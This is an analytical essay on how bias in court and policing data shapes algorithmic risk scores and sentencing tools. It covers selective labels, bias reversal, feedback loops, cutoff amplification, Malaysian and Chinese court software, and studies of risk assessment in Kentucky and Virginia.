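No one can tell from bail data whether a defendant whom a judge detained before trial would have returned to court, since only released defendants can miss a hearing. Such gaps are called selective labels because an earlier decision determined which outcomes anyone could observe.

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019), an economics paper with almost the same title as Mayson's article, shows that a prejudiced decision-maker can leave behind data that make the victims of the prejudice look good, the opposite of what one might assume. The paper's main case is police searches, and a small hypothetical example shows how this can happen.

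In a hypothetical example, 20 of every 100 people whom officers stop look nervous. Half of those 20 carry contraband, as do 5% of the other 80, so 14 of the 100 carry it. These numbers are the same for Black and white people. Officers search every Black person they stop but only the white people who look nervous, and they don't record who looked nervous. A program trained on these records learns different things depending on what its designers ask it to predict.

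| What the program predicts | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 14% | 50% |
| Whether officers searched | 100% | 20% |
| A search that found contraband, among everyone stopped | 14% | 10% |

The program in the top row rates white people as far more likely to carry contraband, because the only white people in its data are the nervous ones. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove that, under their assumptions, such a program becomes more favourable to a group as officers become more biased against it. The other two programs inherit the officers' bias. The program in the second row imitates the officers, so it repeats their decision to search every Black person. The third treats everyone officers did not search as carrying nothing, including the white people who were carrying contraband.

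Rambachan and Roth also tested this on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which cover more than four million stops between 2008 and 2013. They kept the stops that led to a search, excluded the officers' stated reasons from the programs' inputs, and deleted some of the searches to create datasets with different amounts of racial bias. As the bias grew, the other two programs placed more Black people in the riskier half, but the program that predicted contraband among people searched placed fewer there. Because Rambachan and Roth created the bias themselves, the test doesn't show how often this reversal happens in practice.

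The same logic applies to bail. A judge who is prejudiced against Black defendants may release only those who make an unusually good impression. If such impressions help predict new arrests at all, the released Black defendants will have fewer of them than released white defendants with the same recorded history, and a tool fitted to those outcomes will rate Black defendants as safer.

This depends on the judge having some skill at reading signs that are missing from the data, and on an accurate record of what happened next. Rambachan and Roth assume no label bias, which is a strong assumption when the outcome is arrest. A bail score can suffer from both selective labels and label bias, and the two may skew the score in opposite directions. Tools that imitate sentencing decisions mostly avoid selective labels, because every convicted person receives some sentence.

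### What remains after race is deleted

The most common precaution, deleting race from the inputs, often achieves little because other inputs act as proxies, as with COMPAS. Written judgments present the same problem. According to *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*, uneven anonymisation can remove the facts that explain a decision but leave in a postcode, an employer or a school.

If the other inputs together identify a defendant's race perfectly, deleting race makes no difference. The tool still inherits or reverses the bias, depending on what the outcome column contains. If the inputs identify race only roughly, the effect of the officers' bias is harder to predict. Rambachan and Roth show that as the bias grows, the gap between the average predictions for Black and white people can then move in the opposite direction from the gap in a tool that uses race. The direction depends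 on whether the recorded details of the Black people whom officers search only because of the bias are more like those of the average Black person or the average white person.

Neighbourhood data can distort a risk score even if everyone is of the same race. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses a simplified model in which people live in areas with heavy or light policing, and those in heavily policed areas are more likely to be caught for the same conduct. Adding neighbourhood to the risk score improves its predictions of arrest, but also makes people in heavily policed areas wrongly appear more likely to commit crime. In some settings of the model, the score predicted offending better without neighbourhood.

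Designers who choose inputs in the usual way would miss this, because the records they use to test a formula also contain arrests, so the harmful input would seem worth keeping. Dropping an input helps if it mainly reflects how closely the police watch people. It helps less if the input, such as earlier convictions, may reflect both police attention and actual offending, because removing it could make the score worse at predicting either.

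### A tool fitted to past sentences

Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, have used sentencing software in real cases since February 2020. Sarawak Information Systems, a firm owned by the Sarawak government, built it with the judiciary to make sentences more consistent. It first covered drug possession in Sabah and later rape in Sarawak. A magistrate enters facts about the offender and the offence, and the software recommends a sentence based on past sentences in similar cases. The court does not have to follow the recommendation.

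*As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022) reports that the firm said it had removed the "race" variable to address concerns about bias. Several personal details stayed in, and the states' chief judge listed employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals in an interview with Liew, in *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*. AI Atlas' *Malaysia* (2026), an Oxford University guide, describes a similar list for the version that courts in the rest of the country use, along with the offender's criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity of drugs.

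The exact formula is not public. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, had to hypothesise about the tool's components from what one judgment disclosed, and they discuss linear regression as one possible method. Linear regression works like the logistic formula for risk scores, except that it predicts a quantity, here the number of months in prison:

months = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

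Suppose that the tool works this way and that magistrates used to give foreigners two months more than citizens for the same drugs and the same record. The fitted weight on being a foreigner would be two months, which the tool would add to its recommended sentence for every foreigner. Deleting race from the data would not remove this penalty. Doing so might increase the penalty, if magistrates had been reacting to race and nationality is a good predictor of race. Before deleting the race column, the designers could have used it to help check whether past sentences in Borneo contained such a pattern.

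Judges do not always follow the recommendations. Court representatives told Mohd Nizam in 2021 that magistrates consulted the tool in more than 90% of cases. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, found that they followed the recommendation in a third of the cases it analysed. In an early case involving 0.01 grams of methamphetamine, the tool suggested ten months and the magistrate imposed twelve, to deter others. An appeal court later reduced the sentence without explaining why.

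### Facts missing from the file

The listed inputs do not include remorse, pressure from a violent partner or a sick child at home. The chief judge accepted that the inputs may omit what is unique to a case and gave this as a reason for leaving the final decision to the judge. In the Khazanah analysis, some judges reduced the suggested sentence because of mitigating factors. Unrecorded details also accounted for some of the decisions that the Texas bail models could not predict.

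A missing fact always makes a tool less accurate about individuals. Suppose judges gave eight months to offenders who showed remorse and twelve to those who didn't, and half showed it. A tool that has no data on remorse will recommend ten months for everybody, which is two months more than the judges gave those who showed remorse.

This turns into bias against a group if the missing fact is more common in some groups than in others, or if judges perceive it more often in some groups. Judges may find remorse more convincing in a defendant who has a steady job and speaks as they do. The tool would then learn to associate employment with shorter sentences, and would give shorter sentences to employed defendants who feel no remorse than to unemployed defendants who do.

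Even a language model that reads the whole case file can use only the facts somebody wrote down. Mohd Nizam reports the sentencing scholar Cyrus Tata's view that computerised sentencing brings a "loss of narrative", because it turns a person's circumstances into a list of characteristics. A busy court's paperwork can do the same before any software is involved. A defendant whose lawyer had ten minutes to prepare will have a thinner file than one whose lawyer commissioned a psychologist's report.

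### Cases missing from the collection

Most disputes never produce a judgment because, as Valvoda and colleagues explain, lawyers usually exchange their claims and settle before trial. A collection of judgments therefore omits many disputes that were too clear or too expensive to fight. It also omits tenants who give up and move out after the landlord's first letter. If people with less money settle on worse terms, those settlements will be missing from the model's training data.

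Collections that hold only published or appealed decisions are narrower still. Appeal courts typically reconsider the legal arguments and accept the facts as the trial judge found them. If a trial judge wrongly disbelieved a witness, the appeal judgment will usually repeat that version of the facts, and a model trained on it has no other version to learn from. If a defendant could not afford to appeal an unjust sentence, no appeal judgment exists. Valvoda and colleagues base their warnings on how courts work, not on measurements of the resulting bias, and the size of the effect will vary between collections.

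The evidence is firmer for harm from applying a tool to people its data barely covered. Canada's prison service made decisions about Indigenous prisoners using risk tools developed and tested mainly on non-Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the service had breached its legal duty to keep its information accurate, because it knew of concerns that the tools were culturally biased but had not taken reasonable steps to check them. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* notes that the court did not ban such tools.

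Malaysia is a current example of the same risk. The designers got sentences directly from the courts through a digital case system, so they did not need to rely on published judgments. But the training data covered only 2014 to 2019, which the Khazanah institute considered rather limited. Courts in Kuala Lumpur began using the software in 2021 for 20 types of crime, and AI Atlas reports that the tool still bases its recommendations outside Borneo on sentences imposed in Sabah and Sarawak. In a Kuala Lumpur assault case that year, the tool proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the magistrate imposed 1,800. This case alone does not show whether the data were unsuitable or the magistrate was severe.

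### Mayson's argument about prediction

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that technical repairs for these problems cannot reach the main source of racial inequality in risk assessment, which is prediction itself. Any prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate prediction will be that police will arrest them more often in the future, whether it comes from a formula or from a judge's experience. Mayson compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past, with an algorithm giving a clearer reflection than a judge's intuition.

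Mayson calculates that the Black arrest rate in the United States in 2017 was at least twice the white rate for every category of crime except three related to alcohol, and about seven times as high for murder and robbery. These ratios might reflect biased policing, or real differences in offending produced by centuries of discrimination and poverty. Mayson insists on separating the two explanations because they call for different responses. If the records are distorted and nobody can correct them, the state should not use them to justify detention. If they are accurate, changing the algorithm would only hide a real difference, and most victims of the crimes it then failed to predict would be Black, since most crime takes place within racial groups.

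Bias reversal refutes the slogan "bias in, bias out", but it weakens Mayson's argument less, because that argument is about how often the predicted event appears in the data. In the stop-and-search example, searches of Black people found contraband less often than searches of white people, and the program predicted that the same pattern would continue.

The neighbourhood model more directly challenges Mayson's claim that restricting the inputs cannot remove a disparity without compromising the tool. Under label bias, removing an input can make a tool worse at predicting arrest but better at predicting crime. Mayson would likely answer that designers cannot know which inputs to remove unless they know the true offending rates, which they generally do not. Survey estimates like those for Harris County weaken this answer for offences that victims or users report to surveys, but much less for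 crimes that people conceal from interviewers as well as from the police.

Replacing judges with algorithms may also change the amount of inequality. Mayson expects a judge's own predictions to be just as unequal as an algorithm's. But Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, observes that a procedure that accurately sorts people by some unevenly distributed quality reproduces the existing pattern in ways that a more random procedure would not. Judges might therefore reproduce less of the past's inequality if their predictions are less accurate than an algorithm's. This is a weak argument for judges, since a lottery would reproduce even less and would detain harmless people as readily as dangerous ones. Judges may also add their own prejudices.

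Mayson proposes changing what courts do with a prediction. A high score could lead to help, such as a job placement or drug treatment, instead of detention. False alarms would then be far less harmful, but label bias would still cause harm. In the worked example, group B has as many future offenders as group A but half the average score, so a court that offered help to people with high scores would give most of it to group A.

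## How a bias can grow or become fixed

Re and Solow-Niederman's second premise is that decisions based on biased data repeat the bias and may make it worse. Those are different effects, and a bias can also become fixed without growing. Suppose judges have been jailing one group ten percentage points more often than another in similar cases. A tool reproduces the bias if its decisions show the same ten-point gap, and amplifies it if the gap widens. The bias becomes fixed if the gap is harder to change than it was before the court adopted the tool.

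People often offer evidence of one effect as evidence of another. In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin (2026) draw on their study of a Shanghai system to warn that such an algorithm "replicates and amplifies" old patterns. But the figures they report measure how long cases took and how often judges accepted prosecutors' recommendations. They don't compare groups of defendants, so they can't show that a gap between them widened.

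### How a cutoff widens a gap

Suppose judges jailed 55% of group A and 45% of group B in cases that were otherwise identical. A model that outputs these rates only reproduces the gap. If it is designed to output the most likely outcome instead, it will return jail for everyone in group A and release for everyone in group B. The same thing happens if the model outputs the percentages and a judge jails everyone above 50%.

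The example is extreme because the only information the model has about each defendant is their group. Suppose it also has information on whether each case is serious, and half the cases in each group are. In group A, judges jailed defendants in 95% of serious cases and 15% of minor ones. In group B, they did so in 85% and 5%, so each group's average is the same as before. The most likely outcome is now jail in every serious case and release in every minor one, whatever the group.

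| | Group A jailed | Group B jailed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past judges | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Model that reports the average | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Likeliest outcome, group known | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Likeliest outcome, group and seriousness known | 50% | 50% | none |

A cutoff can therefore erase a gap as well as widen it. It widens the gap when many cases lie close to the cutoff and group membership decides which side they fall on. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) proves a related result for calibrated models that sort people into categories. Assigning each person to their most likely category distorts the totals most when the inputs carry no information, because everyone then lands in the largest category. The distortion cannot exceed the model's predictive error.

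Better engineering may not solve the problem if the outcome is hard to predict. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that when the data barely separate two outcomes and one is only slightly more common, even the most accurate possible classifier can predict the more common one nearly every time. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found amplification in controlled experiments mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the outcome. This may well be the case in courts, since a defendant's address and job can reveal their group, while missed hearings are hard to predict.

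Bias can also grow during training, before anyone sets a cutoff. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show that when one group in the data is much larger than another, standard training can produce a model that fits the majority and neglects information that matters only for the minority. They also calculate the minimum extra training needed to get beyond that model.

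The evidence from real risk scores is mixed. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) found that amplification in COMPAS predictions was close to zero at almost every cutoff. But ProPublica's figures imply that the gap between Black and white defendants was twice as large in the share rated higher risk (24 points) as in recorded reoffending (12 points). Yet COMPAS rated only slightly more people higher risk than went on to reoffend. Whether COMPAS amplified the gap seems to depend on the cutoff and on the measure of amplification.

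A tool can be unfair without amplifying bias. *Directional Bias Amplification* itself makes this point about COMPAS, which has unequal false positive rates. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an extreme example in which half the people in each of two groups deserve a favourable decision. The tool gives favourable decisions to half of each group, but it is always right about one group and always wrong about the other.

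### How a feedback loop runs away

In a feedback loop, a model's decisions shape its own later training data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses such a loop in software that uses crime records to decide where police patrol. The paper's model has one officer who covers two areas, A and B, and an urn with a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each in B. Each day goes as follows.

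1. The software draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, the software adds another ball of the same colour.
4. The other area adds nothing, because nobody was there to look.

This officer has no prejudices and finds crime at its true rate wherever the software sends them. The records still go wrong.

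If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose probabilities depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. An urn that starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones will settle at 60% red on average, and usually between 50% and 70%. If past officers recorded those 60 crimes because they patrolled A too heavily, the old bias becomes fixed, although on average it does not grow. The software will probably go on favouring A, and new data will never reveal that the areas are alike.

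If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get about 52% of the patrols. But once the urn is 60% black, the officer finds a crime in B on 6.6% of days (60% × 11%) and in A on 4% of days (40% × 10%). About 62% of the new balls are therefore black, so the black share rises above 60% and the officer goes to B even more often. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

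This process can be very slow. A rough calculation from the same model suggests that an urn starting with 100 balls of each colour would need around 300,000 discovered crimes before black balls outnumbered red ones by two to one. It goes faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with figures for drug crime in Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. They paired the area with the most recorded incidents with the one that had the second most. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days it ended up with practically all of them.

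Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the records whether or not an officer is nearby. When reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of the patrols, which is much closer to the correct figure but still too high.

Ensign and colleagues also offer a correction. Whenever the officer finds a crime, the software draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the two draws differ in colour. If the officer spends 90% of days in A, this discards 90% of the crimes found there and only 10% of those found in B. With r as the share of red balls and λ as an area's crime rate, the daily chances of adding a ball are:

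red: r × λ_A × (1 − r)

black: (1 − r) × λ_B × r

Both lines contain r and (1 − r), so the new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates, regardless of how often the officer visits each area. The same filter worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial patrol program, without any change to the program, although the program's predictions remained noisy. The correction may fail if officers overlook more crime in one area than in the other, which is again label bias.

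### Whether courts have the same loop

Ensign and colleagues think that tools for predicting reoffending may have similar feedback loops, because courts learn whether people reoffend only if they release them. But the urn model does not apply directly to these tools. In that model, the bias keeps growing because the software counts crimes without adjusting for how often the officer looked. A risk score is fitted to a rate, the share of released defendants who have a new arrest, and releasing fewer people from a group does not by itself raise that rate.

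Detention is more likely to preserve an error than to enlarge it, and the errors it preserves are those that keep people in jail. Suppose a court uses a tool to estimate each defendant's risk of missing a hearing, and detains everyone whose estimate is above 20%. If the tool puts a group's risk at 30% when it is really 15%, the court detains all its members and never sees how many would have attended, so no later data correct the estimate. If the tool puts another group's risk at 10% when it is really 25%, the court releases its members and records the hearings they miss, and retraining on those records raises the estimate.

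Real courts release some people whom a tool marks as high risk, so new records for a group will usually become less frequent rather than stop. Selective labels may still distort those records.

A process closer to the urn model could occur after release. If a high score leads to weekly reporting and drug tests, officers will discover more breaches, and those breaches may raise the person's next score. To apply the correction from the policing model, a court would need to know how closely officers had watched each person.

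Tools that imitate sentencing decisions can be trained more directly on their own output. Suppose the court in the first example follows the model that predicts the most likely outcome in half its cases and decides the rest as before. The next year's records will show jail for 77.5% of group A and 22.5% of group B. A new model trained on those records would reproduce a 55-point gap even if it only outputs averages.

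All these loops require retraining. Malaysia's sentencing software learned only from sentences that predate it, so its output did not feed back into its training data, but it kept reproducing the sentencing patterns in those older cases.

### China's similar-case and warning systems

China offers the clearest case of past sentences shaping new ones through software, because its judges must search for similar cases before ruling. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, tested whether the search results affect the sentence. They recruited 94 criminal law students, most of whom had passed the national judicial exam, and asked them to sentence the offenders in four violent crimes. Each crime came with six past cases, which the researchers had selected to be balanced, harsher than usual or more lenient than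 usual. The students' average sentences, in months, were as follows.

| Crime | Lenient list | Balanced list | Harsh list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Robbery | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Rape | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 |
| Murder | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 |

The harsh lists led to significantly longer sentences than the balanced lists for every crime except injury, while the lenient lists made no significant difference. If judges respond the same way, search engine errors would tend to lengthen sentences. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that students have little experience of sentencing. The experiment also did not compare groups of defendants.

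Some Chinese courts also warn judges whose sentences are unusual. The Diplomat (2019) described a function that automatically alerts a judge's superiors when a judgment differs greatly from those in similar cases. In Jiangsu province, the software predicts a sentence, compares it with the judge's, and issues a warning if the two differ by more than a fixed limit, according to the University of Oxford's *China*, a guide to AI in Chinese criminal justice. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) reports from fieldwork that judges must justify such departures to court leaders before they can proceed. A provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

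Courts have good reasons to check for unusual sentences. In *量刑自由裁量权的边界* (2021), the legal scholar Wu Yuhao analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, injury and traffic offences. Differences between judges explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to their colleagues' usual practice, but a few departed from it markedly, some for several types of crime. Wu proposes that courts concentrate on those few judges.

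This would help a defendant who drew an unusually harsh judge, but it would not correct a bias that the judges share. Suppose every judge in a province gives migrants twelve months for a theft that would earn a local resident ten. The prediction for a migrant will be twelve months. If the limit is 15%, a judge who gives a migrant ten months will trigger a warning, because the sentence is 17% below the prediction, while colleagues who still give twelve will get no warning. A study that measures differences between judges cannot detect this bias either.

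Officially, judges remain free to depart from the software. China's top judge said in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear responsibility (Caixin Global, 2026). But only judges who depart from the software have to explain why. Fan Chuanming (2025), in *被敞视的法官*, a study of digital supervision in Chinese courts, argues that such monitoring makes rulings more orderly but easily makes them uniform only in form.

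The measured effects come mostly from Shanghai, where prosecutors use the "206 System" to find similar cases and recommend sentences. Wu and Lin report that judges accepted 75.8% of the recommendations made with the system's help and 65.6% of the others. Cases with AI assistance also took 23% less time. The acceptance rate may be higher because the software pulled prosecutors and judges towards the same past sentences, or because prosecutors used it in more routine cases. Wu and Lin's fieldwork suggests that prosecutors find it very hard to depart from the system's recommended sentence once they have seen it on the screen.

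### Technological-legal lock-in

The Chinese systems put pressure on judges who depart from past practice. In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof thinks that court software could slow legal change even if nobody punishes such judges. Law normally changes as judges gradually revise rules in new cases, as experience changes the judges themselves, and as younger judges replace those who retire. Software changes only if somebody retrains it on newer data and pays for the work. Crootof expects court systems to lag behind society unless the law requires and funds regular updates.

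Several things could prevent those updates. Officials get used to a system and build other procedures around it, and companies that profit from it lobby to keep it. Crootof imagines a "technological deep state" that resists the policies of a newly elected government. The choices built into code are also hard to see. Crootof compares code to the highways, railway lines and zoning rules that American communities used to reinforce racial segregation after 1948. Decades later, people could mistake the resulting pattern for the residents' own choice. In the same way, judges may come to see a tool's categories as the natural way to think about a case.

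Letting a human judge overrule the software may not be enough to keep a bias from becoming fixed, because courts tend to reserve overrides for exceptional cases. If society changes its mind about a rule, the unfair results will be the routine ones. Crootof mentions the very different sentences that US law prescribed for crack and powder cocaine. A judge looking for unusual results would have seen another long sentence for crack as normal.

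Devins, Felin and colleagues (2017), in *The Law and Big Data*, add that law needs disagreement among judges in order to adapt. One judge tries a new reading of a rule, and others copy it or reject it. A model that steers everyone towards the average removes these experiments, and the next model then learns from more uniform decisions. Devins and colleagues compare the danger to herding in financial markets, where traders copy one another instead of assessing the facts. Wang Yijue (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, is similarly concerned that automated sentencing in China makes judgment based on experience less flexible.

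The US Federal Sentencing Guidelines, a kind of algorithm on paper, are the closest thing to a historical test in these arguments. Judges added up points for the offence and the offender's record, then read a mandatory sentence range off a chart. Congress wanted consistency, but according to Devins and colleagues the system also gave prosecutors more power and became a "one-way upward ratchet" in severity. Some judges resigned in protest. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory because they let judges increase sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The episode supports the claim that judges may be unable to correct a formula they apply. It also shows that a formula can become rigid without software, and that a court can loosen it.

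A society might use AI adjudication to lock in a rule deliberately, for example to protect a ban on discrimination from judges who would erode it. Crootof compares this to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. The difficulty is deciding who chooses the rule, because a company may write its own priorities into the code, and even an elected legislature would be binding its successors.

### One model in many courts

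A model's bias can reach further than a single judge's because it affects every court that uses the model. Chinese courts are moving towards shared systems. Judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, with help from a language-model system that covers 85 procedures. Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that courts in dozens more cities will now introduce it. The Shenzhen system is built on a model from the Supreme People's Court, and courts in several provinces have adopted systems related to the 206 System, according to the University of Oxford guide. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* encourage courts at different levels to share data and AI services.

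When courts share a model, its biases become more widespread and harder to notice. Wu Yuhao could identify unusual judges in Beijing only because other judges had sentenced similar offenders differently. If every court follows one model, no other court provides a comparison, and the model's mistakes look like normal practice. A central authority could preserve a comparison by giving some courts a different model or none.

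AI-drafted judgments could carry the same bias into later models. Luo reports that experimental systems in China can draft a whole judgment, from the facts to the verdict, and that judges in one Jiangsu court called the result "multiple-choice justice". Once a judge signs such a draft, it may enter the database that later systems use to retrieve cases or learn to write judgments. Suppose one old judgment in ten accepts an unusual argument for leniency. If software drafts half of the new judgments and never raises that argument, and judges do not add it, the share among new judgments falls to one in twenty. The next system will have fewer examples to learn from and may also leave the argument out. The argument could become rarer without anyone deciding that it was wrong.

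That last loop is still a prediction, since neither Luo's fieldwork nor the Shanghai figures measure what happens to a model trained on judgments that an earlier model drafted. The arguments for amplification by cutoff and for the policing loop are mathematical, and they hold wherever a real system meets their assumptions. Wang and colleagues provide experimental evidence for one link in the sentencing loop, the influence of retrieved cases on new sentences. Warnings to judges and the spread of shared models are documented. No before-and-after comparison shows that a gap between groups grew, or lasted longer, because a court adopted such a system.

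### Updating software and updating precedent

The best reply to Crootof is that software is easier to change than law. Suppose a sentencing tool adds two months to foreigners' sentences. Once someone with authority decides to stop this, a programmer can set the weight to zero overnight, and every court will use the corrected model the next morning. If human judges had the same habit, an appeal court would have to wait for a suitable case, then rely on hundreds of judges to read its ruling and change what they do. Crootof cites a proposal by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh to replace AI judges every three years, which is much faster than retirement replaces human ones.

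This is a good answer to the claim that code is rigid, but Crootof's argument is mainly about the people who would have to order the change. The examples so far suggest that they can be slow to do so. Broward County left the COMPAS test for women unused, and Malaysia still applies Borneo's sentencing data to the rest of the country. Programming was not the main obstacle in either place. A language model is also harder to edit than a formula, because no single weight stores the two extra months, and retraining the model to remove one bias may change other behavior.

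## What risk scores did to disparities in real courts

American courts have used risk scores long enough that researchers can compare judges' decisions with and without them. The effects were smaller than either supporters or critics predicted. In several places, the racial gap depended heavily on which recommendations judges accepted.

### Two sources of a gap

Suppose a tool rates 50% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants as low risk and recommends against jailing them. Judges accept the recommendation for 60% of the low-risk white defendants and 50% of the low-risk Black defendants, and jail everyone else.

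| | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends no jail | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Would avoid jail if judges accepted 60% for both | 30% | 24% | 6 points |
| Actually avoid jail | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

Six of the ten points in the final gap come from the tool's ratings and four from the judges' choices. An audit of the scores would miss the four points from the judges.

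Neither part shows whether the tool amplified the gap, because that depends on how wide it was before.

### The promise of the 2018 simulation

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known case for risk scores in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained an algorithm on the records of roughly 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the algorithm predicted missed hearings.

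Selective labels make such a test difficult, since nobody knows whether the people in jail would have attended their hearings. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by comparing lenient and strict judges, who saw similar defendants because courts assigned cases more or less at random. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released and simulated jailing those the algorithm rated riskiest, until the jail rate matched a stricter judge's. Everyone the algorithm picked had gone free, so the records showed who had missed a hearing. Jailing the algorithm's picks would have prevented more missed hearings than the stricter judges' additional detentions did.

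Extending this to the whole city required assumptions about the people whom even lenient judges had jailed. Under those assumptions, using the algorithm could have cut missed hearings by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed hearings.

The algorithm did not reduce racial disparity by itself. When it ranked defendants only by risk, Black and Hispanic people made up about 90% of those it would jail, compared with 89% under the judges. When it had to jail the same share of every group, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 82%, which was their share of all defendants, and missed hearings still fell by about 23%. The simulation therefore showed that a court could greatly reduce disparity with little loss of accuracy by setting different cutoffs for different races, which none of the courts described below did.

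### Kentucky's bail law

Kentucky had required judges to use risk scores for seven years by the time that simulation appeared. Under a 2011 law, judges had to consider a score in every bail decision and release people with low or moderate scores without money bail, unless the judge gave a reason not to. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change.

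Judges started to require money bail less often, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. One likely reason is that some of those now released without paying would previously have paid. As more defendants were released, missed hearings and new arrests before trial also increased. The change in judges' behaviour then faded. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial effect had gone by the beginning of 2016, and that Kentucky had no penalties for judges who ignored the scores.

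Stevenson found no difference in how much the law helped white and Black defendants after allowing for different trends across the state. The law had appeared to help white defendants more because judges in rural, mostly white areas changed their practice more than judges in the cities.

For example, suppose judges everywhere release 60% of defendants. After a reform, rural judges release 72% and city judges 64%, each still treating Black and white defendants alike. If 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants have rural cases, the statewide release rate rises to 70.4% for white defendants and 65.6% for Black defendants, which opens a gap of nearly five points.

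Stevenson's adjustment tests whether the score changed how a given court treated the two groups. The statewide gap still matters, because Black defendants as a whole benefited less from the reform.

Some judges seem to have treated Black and white defendants differently. The economist Alex Albright, in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that Kentucky judges were more likely to overrule the recommendation of release without money bail for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. The judges may have had good reasons that aren't in the data, but setting the same default for everyone evidently still allowed them to make exceptions unequally.

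### Virginia's sentencing worksheet

Virginia used its tool at sentencing instead of bail. The state abolished parole in 1994 and expected its prisons to fill up. To free space for violent offenders, the legislature told a new sentencing commission to develop a risk score that would keep some people convicted of drug and property crimes out of prison, according to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*.

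The tool is a worksheet on which an official adds up points for factors such as age, sex and criminal record. A total below a cutoff produces a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison, such as probation. The commission set the points using a statistical analysis of past offenders, and they change only when the commission revises them, not automatically with new cases. To compare the tool with machine learning, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac had to build a separate model, which they describe in the *Online Appendix* (2023) to their study. The worksheet counts as AI adjudication in the broad sense, because its points come from past data, but it has little in common with a language model.

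The recommendation covered the 46% of eligible offenders who scored as low risk in 2016, according to *Judging Risk*, a law review article on how Virginia's judges use the tool.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how sentences changed after the tool came into use across the state. Judges responded by giving shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. These changes largely cancelled out, and the study detected no reduction in incarceration and no gain in public safety. An earlier brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that judges diverted 34% of offenders before the tool came into use and 33% after.

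Stevenson and Doleac found racial disparities both in Virginia's risk scores and in how judges used them. Judges were more likely to accept a lenient recommendation for a white defendant than for a Black one. But Virginia's sentences were already quite unequal before the tool arrived, and the 2019 version of their paper found no statewide effect on racial disparity. In the courts that used the tool most, sentences for Black defendants became harsher relative to those for white defendants. This is some of the most direct evidence that a risk score can widen a racial gap in sentencing, though it is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial because courts that chose to rely on the tool may have differed from the rest in other ways.

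### Less jail for low-risk offenders, but not equally

A second study of Virginia reached a more favourable conclusion about jail. Yi-Jen Ho, a professor of management science, and two co-authors examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. Tulane University's press release on the study, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), describes the points worksheet as AI. A recommendation made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. It also shortened jail terms by an average of almost a month.

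This can be consistent with Stevenson and Doleac. Suppose that half of 100 offenders are low risk. Without the tool, 34 offenders avoid jail: 20 who are low risk and 14 who are not. With the tool, 33 avoid jail: 23 who are low risk and 10 who are not. Low-risk offenders are now 15% more likely to avoid jail, but the courts jail one more person overall. Researchers would find greater leniency if they studied only people with low scores, but almost no change if they studied everyone.

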